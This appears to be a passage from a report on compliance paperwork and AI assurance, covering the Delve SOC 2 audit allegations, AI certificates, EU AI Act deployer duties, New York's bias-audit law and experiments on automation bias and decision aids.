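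Randomised studies avoid that problem, and two from outside computer security show that inspections can work. California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms for inspection at random. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The inspectors worked for the state, arrived uninvited and could impose fines.

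The second study changed who paid the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

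The experiment showed that auditors from the same profession, checking the same kind of factory against the same limits, can produce either nearly worthless reports or useful ones. It changed several things at once, so the effect of each is unknown. In the SOC 2 market, as in Gujarat's old system, the company being audited picks and pays the auditor. This makes false passes more likely, but it doesn't show how common they are. A second team can also measure smoke from a chimney more easily than a company's security over the past six months.

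### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous author accused the compliance platform Delve of mass-producing false passes (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. It had raised $32 million in its latest funding round and says it had more than 1,700 customers. DeepDelver claimed to work for one of those customers and to have compared notes with several others.

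The evidence was a spreadsheet, publicly accessible by mistake, with links to hundreds of customers' audit reports. DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports and found that 493 contained the same sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" and 492 contained the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies. All 259 Type II reports contained the same conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing. It stated that the auditor could not test the control because "there no security incidents reported".

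Another control in all 259 reports concerned significant changes to people and their roles. Every report gave the same reason for not testing it, that no such changes had occurred. This sentence almost certainly came from a template, since startups hire and lose people all the time. Even if each company independently had a 99% chance of a period without a significant change, the chance that all 259 had one would be only about 7%. With a more realistic 90% chance each, it would be about one in 700 billion.

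DeepDelver also described the public trust page, where a Delve customer could show buyers its security measures. According to DeepDelver, customers could publish a full page as soon as they logged in, before they had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's own company listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, and data recovery rehearsals, but the company had done neither. More than half of the listed measures were allegedly missing, and the list was the same before and after the audit.

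Delve denied faking anything. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it does not issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and form their own opinions. It said that overlap between reports was expected because many customers adopt the same controls, and that its prewritten policies and board minutes were templates for customers to modify. This initial response did not address the status pages.

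The defence is more convincing for the descriptions of controls than for the auditor's conclusions. Two startups may sensibly adopt the same controls and describe them in the same words, but an auditor's conclusions should depend on what the auditor found at each company. Delve said that customers edited a draft report before the auditors tested the controls and issued the final one. DeepDelver says the drafts already contained the conclusions, even where the customer had not yet described its own business. The leaked files appear to have been largely or entirely drafts, so the main question is how much the auditors changed before signing. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply signed, while Delve says they did independent work.

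Even if Delve's account is true and every auditor acted honestly, checkbox assurance could still happen. Delve says customers are responsible for revising its templates. DeepDelver admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. If many customers also clicked "accept" without revising the templates, their documents would have described security that did not exist, even if nobody at Delve forged anything.

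Both sides agree that Delve's software filled in about 70% of a security questionnaire that a potential buyer had sent to DeepDelver's company. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, cites this as proof that the AI works. DeepDelver complains that dozens of the answers were false because the software based them on the inaccurate policies. The completion rate can't settle the dispute because it counts false answers as well as correct ones.

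#### What the buyers did

The most useful part of DeepDelver's account for deployers may be its description of the buyers. Some large companies never looked at the report or the status page and "just tick some internal box". Others sent questionnaires and asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The company selling to them could not answer honestly, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. This is one anonymous company's story, but it would be an embarrassing one to invent, and it suggests that buyers can uncover problems hidden by a report if they ask even modest follow-up questions.

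IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own stated controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists for each. A buyer could ask a vendor for the same evidence. If half of the measures on a status page were missing, a random check of five would include at least one of them 97% of the time. A dishonest vendor could still invent the evidence, but a specific request would at least force it to either lie again or admit that the measure is missing.

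The most striking evidence was the repetition across reports, which became obvious only when someone compared hundreds of them. Buyers could not have spotted it, because each buyer normally sees one report at a time, and a single templated report may look professional. The practitioner jcmunera observes in *Too Sassy for Compliance* that startups with hardly any security history can end up with packages that look just like those of mature organisations.

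#### What has been established since

By early April Delve had changed its tone but still maintained its denial. Kaushik conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, although in March it had described its auditors as established and accredited. It had also stopped any automation that interacted with audit workflows, and it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. These measures suggest that something was wrong with the audits, but they are not an admission of fabrication.

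Kaushik also alleged that the accuser was an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen its data. If so, the accuser may have selected the evidence to do as much damage as possible. But that would not explain why the same faulty sentence appeared in 259 reports.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the standards for SOC 2 audits, has responded without naming Delve. It said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor and would act against any members who had not followed professional standards. In May it issued new guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that audits fail to meet the standards if they are not designed around each client's risks and so end up with identical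 reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. When reviewers see warning signs, they may now compare several audits from the same firm, often about five. This lets them look for similarities across audits, as the leak let DeepDelver do on a larger scale.

Peer review status can mislead buyers in the same way a certificate can. A new accounting firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols in the programme, according to Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. Until then, the firm can truthfully say it is enrolled although nobody has reviewed its work. A buyer who checks the auditor's status as well as the vendor's may therefore be relying on a second credential that shows little about the quality of the work. Pearlman works for a company that sells risk tools to buyers, but the timing rule comes from the AICPA.

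The market reacted faster than the authorities did. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve and Y Combinator, which had backed it, parted ways. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the customers that said they were moving to rival platforms.

Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a serious breach in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the attackers got in through LiteLLM, a software tool that many AI companies use. One of the lawsuits that followed names the company behind LiteLLM and Delve, which had helped certify that company's compliance. To win the claim against Delve, the plaintiff would presumably have to show that a proper audit would have made a difference, and attackers sometimes breach companies whose audits were genuine.

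The allegations against Delve were still unproven in late May, as Chio (2026) notes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, and none of the AICPA's steps is a finding against the company. Chio runs a business that sells vendor risk software, and so stands to gain if readers conclude that SOC 2 reports are not enough.

A worthless report does not prove that the vendor is unsound. Scape, a Delve customer, states in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve. The same may be true of many other Delve customers. In the hypothetical table, a buyer who learned that a vendor's report meant nothing would lower their confidence in the vendor only slightly, from 72% back to 70%. A buyer who had treated the report as near-certain proof would have a lot of checking to do.

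### Certificates for AI systems

A SOC 2 report covers how a company handles data and has almost nothing to do with whether a chatbot's answers are right. New certificates are meant to cover AI itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for managing AI, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and correct problems. An outside body audits the organisation and issues the certificate.

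ISO 42001 certifies a vendor's management system, not its product. A vendor might have an excellent procedure for recording complaints about its chatbot, and the chatbot might still tell employers to keep their workers' tips. The certificate is some evidence that the vendor would notice such an error and respond. But this is the kind of audit Power worried about, in which the auditor examines the system of control and has to infer the quality of the work. A vendor could also decouple the system from the work by holding its risk meetings on schedule but still launching whatever the sales team had promised.

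AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, assesses the product more directly. It applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and covers areas such as security, safety and reliability. Certification combines a review of the vendor's safeguards with adversarial tests of the agent, which are repeated while the certificate is valid.

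AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents, which could give the insurer a reason to want faults found. If an insurer charges a $20,000 premium to cover a $1 million loss, it loses money when more than 2% of the agents it covers lead to such a claim, so it would want the auditor to reject bad ones. An accounting firm, by contrast, keeps its fee even if it certifies a bad vendor.

This incentive applies only to losses that lead to claims. If a landlord wrongly turns away a tenant on a chatbot's advice, the tenant may never learn that the advice was wrong, and the insurer would pay nothing. Policy exclusions and limits would narrow the incentive further. AIUC also has a commercial interest in wide adoption of its standard, which would be hard to sell if most applicants failed.

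Some of the lessons from security apply to both certificates with little change. Vendors choose and pay their auditors, and buyers want to finish their reviews. Adverse selection is also possible, because a little-known vendor with a doubtful product may gain more from a certificate than a famous vendor does. Whether that happens will depend on how many applicants fail.

An AI certificate is likely to go out of date sooner than an ordinary security certificate. A firewall rule normally stays the same until someone changes it, but a provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. A yearly audit suits such a product badly, which is a good argument for the repeated tests in AIUC-1.

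AI behaviour can be easier for an outsider to check than a vendor's security controls. A city can't inspect a vendor's access records without permission, but if it can get a trial of the chatbot, it can ask 40 questions about local rules. An AI tester can also run thousands of prompts, while a security auditor might sample 25 access requests. The larger sample reduces sampling error, but the prompts still have to cover the right hazards.

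Rahaman's method would also work here. Researchers could build an agent with known faults, such as revealing other customers' records, then submit it for certification and count the faults that the process caught. Certifiers could publish how many applicants fail at the first attempt and how many incidents systems have after certification. No such figures seem to be public for ISO 42001 or AIUC-1, so a buyer can't yet fill in the table for an AI certificate, even roughly.

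## What the law asks of deployers, and how a summary can stand in for it

A certificate or dashboard printout that shows little about a chatbot can still help the deployer's lawyers. If the chatbot harms someone, a court or regulator may ask whether the deployer took reasonable care, and much of the evidence will come from the deployer's files. Laws that require care therefore give deployers a reason to collect documents, and some laws require the documents directly.

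### How a duty of care becomes a duty to keep a file

Suppose two city offices buy the same chatbot to advise shopkeepers. The first spends three days testing it on local questions and fixes the mistakes it finds, but writes nothing down. The second saves a dated page from the vendor's dashboard showing a green grade. A year later someone sues both offices over the chatbot's bad advice. The second office can show the court its saved page, but the first has to rely on its employees' memories of the testing.

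Lawyers who have seen this happen tell their clients to document every check. The advice is sound, but it means staff get more credit for a weak check with a record than for a thorough one without. Exporting a dashboard summary takes a minute, so a busy office will tend to do that. If regulators then ask only whether the file contains an assessment, deployers can in practice meet their duty to take care just by holding a record.

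Testing also carries a legal risk that the export does not. An office that asks 40 questions and gets six wrong answers has written proof of a problem. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, describes this incentive as "deliberate ignorance". Organisations that could be liable for what an investigation finds may decide they are better off not investigating.

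### When a record helps and when it hurts

A record helps most when the law requires the record itself, such as a log of a system's activity. When the law requires care in general, a record helps if it shows that someone considered the relevant risk before making the decision. An AILuminate grade would do little to defend a city in a case about wrong advice on tips, because the other side's lawyer could quote MLCommons, which acknowledges that its test does not check accuracy.

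A warning in the file can make the deployer's position worse. American courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a lawyer would charge $20,000 to review the chatbot's answers about wages, and bad answers could cause losses of $500,000. If the office has good reason to put the chance of those losses at 1%, the expected loss is $5,000 and skipping the review is reasonable. If the dashboard then turns red for legal advice and the best estimate rises to 10%, the expected loss becomes $50,000 and skipping the review is negligent. Courts rarely have numbers this precise, and other legal systems use different tests, but it generally matters whether the deployer could have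 foreseen the harm.

Not opening the dashboard is a poor defence, because courts often ask what a reasonable person in the deployer's position should have known. An office is much safer if it investigates the red mark, finds that the mark came from a test in a language the chatbot doesn't offer, and writes that down.

### Which EU duties apply now

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The shopkeepers' chatbot would probably not be high-risk, so a better example here is a European city that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants.

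The main duties for that city do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The amended regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* show that deployers have three main sets of duties in December 2026:

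- **AI literacy.** Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.
- **Prohibited uses.** The Act bans certain uses of AI outright. Since 2 December, these have included deliberately generating sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- **Transparency.** Since 2 August, deployers have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the same article covers AI that interacts directly with people, such as chatbots, although that duty falls on providers.

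None of these duties would require a city to check whether its chatbot's answers about tips are correct. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any specific level, so an attendance list from an online course might be enough to meet the literacy duty.

The Act exempts systems from the high-risk duties if they were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 without ever being subject to these duties.

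### What a provider's summary can satisfy

Four articles of the Act matter most for the city's hiring tool. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the provider must tell the city. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the known risks. When appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people.

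A good model card could meet most of these requirements, but a single grade could not, because it leaves out the circumstances in which the tool performs badly. The instructions must also be comprehensible to deployers, but the article does not specify how to check this. A provider could publish correct figures in terms that confuse its customers, as the terms in Shen's study confused participants.

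The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns human oversight while the system is in use. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

A summary can list the tool's limits and warn about automation bias, but it can't show that the warning works, and Skitka's "Verify" prompts did not work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can easily check that a tool has a stop button, but it is much harder to find out whether a recruiter would press it when necessary. If the recruiter overrides two of the tool's 200 recommendations, the tool may be very good or the recruiter may not be checking them.

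In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for this bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The article also covers only reliance on the system's own output. It does not mention the official who approved the system because of a green grade, although that official's mistake could affect every applicant.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the city's own duties. The city must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool.

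The city learns how to use and monitor the tool from the provider's information, and must also use that information in any data protection assessment it has to carry out. But the provider doesn't know who will oversee the tool in the city's personnel office, or whether that person can overrule the head of the department, so no summary from a provider can meet those parts of the duty.

Article 26 also requires the city to suspend use of the tool, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, if it has "reason to consider" that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the dashboard turns red for discrimination against women in March and the city keeps using the tool until June, the export meant to protect the city could show when its duty to stop began. The city might reply that one red mark was not reason enough,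 because a few answers can push a score over a threshold. Courts have not had to settle such a dispute, since the duty does not yet apply.

The city must also assess how the tool could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires this assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private company using the same hiring tool would not have to do the assessment.

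The city has to describe how it will use the tool, how often and for how long, whom the tool may affect, what specific harms those people face, and how staff will oversee the tool. It must also plan what to do if the harms occur, including how people can complain, and send the results to the regulator. The city can properly use the provider's summary for the section on harms, but the provider probably doesn't know that many of the city's applicants write in their second language, or who will answer their complaints.

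The article allows a deployer to rely on a provider's existing impact assessment "in similar cases". If regulators interpret "similar" loosely, a city could leave most of the assessment to the provider. The EU's AI Office must also create a questionnaire for these assessments, including an automated tool. Since the July amendments, deployers have been able to copy in or cross-reference parts of their data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but a city could submit a form consisting mostly of text written for another purpose.

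### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a duty to publish a summary works in practice. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission an annual independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results on their websites and notify applicants. Wright and colleagues call it the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

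The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. But employers mostly lease these tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. The law places duties only on the employer, because a city has little power over software companies elsewhere.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

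$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

For a tool that scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a bank and several other employers use the same tool, with these results:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
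| Other employers | 150 of 500 (30%) | 145 of 500 (29%) | 0.97 |
| The bank | 40 of 100 (40%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 0.55 |
| All employers | 190 of 600 (31.7%) | 167 of 600 (27.8%) | 0.88 |

The city's rules let an audit combine data from several employers, and the bank may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data. So the bank could post a ratio of 0.88 even though the tool selected women at its own offices only 55% as often as men. The ratio, like demographic parity, doesn't account for whether the people selected were qualified. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

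Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the bank could publish its 0.55 and still comply with the law. Publishing might be unwise, because a rejected applicant could use the figure in a discrimination claim, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish. The penalty for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as at most $547,500 a year. They note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a low ratio may decide that it is cheaper not to publish.

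### What an employer's silence shows

To find out how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as job applicants would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%).

These figures may not mean that employers were widely ignoring the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

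Employers used this freedom. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer reports that several clients set aside their audits after the city changed the definition in April 2023. They reasoned that people were involved enough in their decisions to keep their tools outside the law. That may have been true, but outsiders can't check.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer broke the law. The 18 audits would mean that 90% complied if 20 of the 391 employers had tools that the law covered, but 9% if 200 did. An employer might also have completed an audit and decided not to post it, or posted it where the students didn't find it.

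The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret too. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, since developers have strong reasons to aim for 0.8, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish. Suppose 1,000 employers audit their tools, and 700 get ratios above 0.8. If 20% of those employers publish and only 2% of the others do, the public will see 140 audits with ratios above 0.8 and six without. About 96% of the published ratios would be above 0.8, compared with 70% of all the ratios.

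The law relies on job seekers to use this information, for example by avoiding an employer with a biased tool or by complaining to the city. Yet the city keeps no central register of audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the organisation's work with Cornell University and Data & Society, concludes that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Even an applicant who reads a notice has no general right to have a person assess their application instead.

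In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews and problems with complaints.

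STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones. It also reports that the department had received only two complaints, and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of compliance, especially since many applicants don't know that software has ranked them. The 17 cases are only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to show how common violations are across the city. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) predicts that the audit's 13 recommendations will push the department towards looking for violations itself instead of waiting for complaints.

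### A toolkit that resists box-ticking

Some researchers have tried to design compliance tools that make people think about harm while they produce the paperwork. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes a free web application for teams developing high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act. British academics and an Italian AI company built it with advice from experts in fields such as law, machine learning and disability.

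The toolkit divides the work into seven areas, including risk, data and consultation with affected people. Each task has an explanation of why it matters and a link to the relevant part of the Act. Most also have a form for recording what the team did. Some tasks go beyond the legal requirements, for example by covering environmental harm, and in one the team considers not using AI at all.

Hollanek and colleagues first planned phases that a team would finish one by one. They replaced these with areas that refer back to each other, so that a team working on its data, for instance, has to reconsider the harms it listed earlier. They also wanted to leave out any sign that a task was complete, but settled on colours instead of tick marks or percentages because busy teams need to see some progress.

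Even so, when 74 people tried the toolkit in three sessions, several asked whether finishing every task would make them fully compliant. In response, the team added an introduction on what users could expect. The question suggests that people will look for a point at which compliance is complete, even when a tool's designers have tried not to show one.

The toolkit also has some features that make checkbox assurance easy. Users can download their answers as a PDF for a future audit, and a company can create a template with prewritten answers to questions that recur across projects. Prewritten answers are sensible for a question about company values, but Delve's customers also began with templates, and at least one admits it never corrected them. Hollanek and colleagues tested whether people found the toolkit usable but left its effectiveness in real projects to future research. The toolkit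 is aimed mainly at product managers who build AI, so a deployer would need to adapt it.

### The case for simple legal checks

A simple rule is useful to a regulator in ways that critics of checkbox assurance can underestimate. An inspector can tell in a few minutes whether an employer's website has an audit from the past year. Finding out whether the employer thought carefully about discrimination could take months, and the employer's lawyers could dispute the answer for years. A law that required only careful thought might be even easier to evade than Local Law 144.

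A simple rule can also set a minimum standard where none existed. Before 2023, New York employers had no duty to publish bias figures for their hiring software. Wright's sample contains only 18 audits, but applicants, journalists and researchers can examine them and ask why a ratio is low. The law also created work for independent auditors, who may find problems that employers would prefer to fix quietly. The comptroller could criticise the department so specifically partly because the law gave the comptroller's auditors something definite to look for.

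This defence is fairly convincing, and the New York evidence supports it more than it first appears to. The worst weakness in Local Law 144 is the test of whether it applies. An employer has to judge how much weight its recruiters give to a score, which is not a simple check, and nobody reviews the answer. The city could instead require every employer above a certain size to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Posting neither would then be a violation, and the city could investigate a sample of the statements and penalise false ones.

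A rule like that would still guarantee only the minimum. The bank could post its combined ratio of 0.88 on time every year and never calculate the ratio of 0.55 for its own applicants. If a court or regulator accepted the posted audit as proof that the bank had taken reasonable care, the bank would have little legal reason to calculate the second ratio.

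## Which displays and procedures improve decisions

The bank's audit would be more useful if it had to include the ratio for the bank's own applicants beside the combined ratio. Like many proposed remedies for weak summaries, this is sensible but untested, because researchers have more often measured whether people like a display than whether they choose better with it. The evidence is somewhat better for changing what officials do before they approve a system, though most of it comes from outside AI purchasing.

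### Showing what a score leaves out

Designers could make four fairly easy changes to a safety dashboard. They could put an interval beside each rank, so that buyers can see when the order is close to random. They could also split results by hazard, split them by user group, and mark untested hazards "not tested" instead of leaving them out, since Pfeuffer's experiment suggests that readers may treat a blank as average.

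The fourth change is to state the expected number of failures at the deployer's own volume of use, such as "about two harmful answers a month" instead of "4%". This first requires estimating how many risky questions the office receives, and that estimate may be as useful as the failure count.

The case for using these changes to help people decide whether to approve AI systems rests on argument and some expert opinion. In *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), ten specialists interviewed about documentation made similar suggestions. Several wanted the size of each subgroup shown prominently. One had thought a model did well for a particular group, but reconsidered after noticing how few examples there were. Another suggested a warning where nobody had run a bias analysis.

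Experiments on a different task support stating risks as counts. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people were much better at working out what a positive medical test meant when they saw numbers of patients instead of percentages. That is a good reason to try counts on a dashboard, but it doesn't show that officials who see them will approve fewer unfit chatbots.

### An interactive model card

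Crisan's team also built an interactive model card and tried it on 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no degree-level training in it. Each analyst first thought aloud while exploring a standard card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative in tone. The analyst then watched a demonstration of the interactive card for the same model and explored that.

The interactive card began with a short summary in plain language and showed technical details only on request. Charts showed the model's performance by race, gender and other characteristics, with a warning when a group was very small. Analysts could also type in their own sentences, see how the model labelled them and disagree with the result.

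Almost half of the 20 analysts could not correctly explain the model's purpose from the standard card. Four thought the model sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the training data for the model. Three of those who answered correctly said they weren't sure. Eighteen analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

The comparison was biased toward the new card because everyone saw it second, after a demonstration and some practice with the same model. The study measured understanding and preference, not whether anyone picked a suitable model. Its most useful finding may be that the standard card failed, which a vendor could partly fix by stating at the top what the system does. Many features that analysts liked, such as definitions and warnings, would work on an ordinary page.

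The card was less successful at making people think about harm. It included ready-made sentences for testing sensitive cases, but only four analysts said such features could prompt discussion. Two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety would give a false sense of security.

Typing in a few sentences could have the same effect. A chatbot that gets 15% of an office's questions wrong would still answer all three of three random questions correctly about 61% of the time (0.85³), and an official who tried three might feel they had tested it.

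### Displays of uncertainty

Recent experiments give little reason to assume that showing uncertainty makes people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking an AI's uncertainty about its answers. When the marks appeared word by word, people's final answers matched the AI's 73.0% of the time, up from 67.4% without any marks. With the word-by-word marks, people agreed with 88.6% of the AI's correct answers and 57.3% of its wrong ones. The study found no significant evidence that any of the displays changed how well people told correct answers from wrong ones.

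A smooth experience doesn't indicate good decisions either. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people in five groups judged an AI's placements in a shared task. Decisions were best when the AI's messages were hedged or when people could see the board, but those two versions also felt the least smooth. The version with generic messages felt the smoothest, and people who used it accepted almost every placement. They also gave the AI the highest rating for understanding its partner, 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for the hedged version. A company that used a satisfaction survey to choose between these designs would probably pick the one that led to the worst decisions.

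*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants solved a logic puzzle and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer, and finally its explanation. Accuracy rose after the AI's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only after the explanation. This rise in confidence fits the definition of false confidence, although it may partly have been a delayed response to the earlier gain in accuracy.

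An uncertainty figure can help only if it is higher when the system is more likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this by having people judge which colour of dot was most common. Four AI assistants were right 66% of the time, but their confidence ranged from useless to almost perfect as a guide to whether they were right. The study reports that more informative confidence improves people's decisions.

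Sampling intervals on a dashboard may not pass this test, because they don't reflect what the testers left out. They need the "not tested" mark beside them.

### Thinking before looking

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

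Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an online experiment, with 199 people in the analysis. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and some immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. One version of this display also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Under cognitive forcing, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

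| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the performance people lost when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but they still did better on those questions without AI. The confidence figure made no detectable difference.

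Forcing brought no clear overall gain, which suggests that it made people slightly worse at using good advice. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the table implies that people given good advice were right about 72% of the time when they saw it immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. At those rates, forcing would improve average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. The five-point loss is uncertain, and a deployer may consider approving a dangerous system much worse than rejecting a good one.

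Participants also found the system more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They trusted and liked it slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Forcing had greater benefits for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so it may be less useful for the staff who don't, and they are the ones who most need it.

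Officials could use the same idea by writing down how likely they think a chatbot is to be fit before they open the dashboard. This takes a few minutes, and they can later compare the estimate with what happened. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between answering first and the other two steps. Their participants could also see the plate of food, whereas an official who knows only the vendor's name has little to base an estimate on. Officials would probably do better to run a local trial and write down a judgment based on the results before looking at the grade.

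A summary that helps people learn may also differ from one that gives the most accurate figure. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices judged whether white blood cells were of a particular type, then saw the AI's prediction as a percentage or a plain category. Later they judged new cells without help. Miscalibrated AI improved the novices' calibration, but they practised on many cells, so the result may not apply to an official who might approve three systems a year.

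### Accountability, dissent and local tests

Holding officials responsible for outcomes alone is a poor way to improve their judgment, because luck can make an official who skipped every check look better than one who investigated carefully. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in their 1999 review of accountability research that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they must explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. In AI purchasing, this would mean having a reviewer ask officials why they trusted a score, without hinting at the preferred answer. This may help less than hoped, since making the pilots in Mosier's study accountable had no significant effect.

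An office could also name someone to argue against the launch. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that small groups produced more and better ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The experiment didn't test decisions to launch AI, but an office may still do better to choose someone with a reason to object, such as the adviser who will have to deal with the chatbot's mistakes. That person needs time to examine the evidence, and protection from the career damage that some of Madaio's participants feared.

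A required local test gives the office new facts instead of making it think harder about old ones. When Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model, it found much lower accuracy than the vendor had reported. No experiment described here compares offices that must run a local test with offices that don't have to, so the case for a requirement rests partly on reasoning rather than experimental evidence. An office could also choose test questions so easy that any system would pass.

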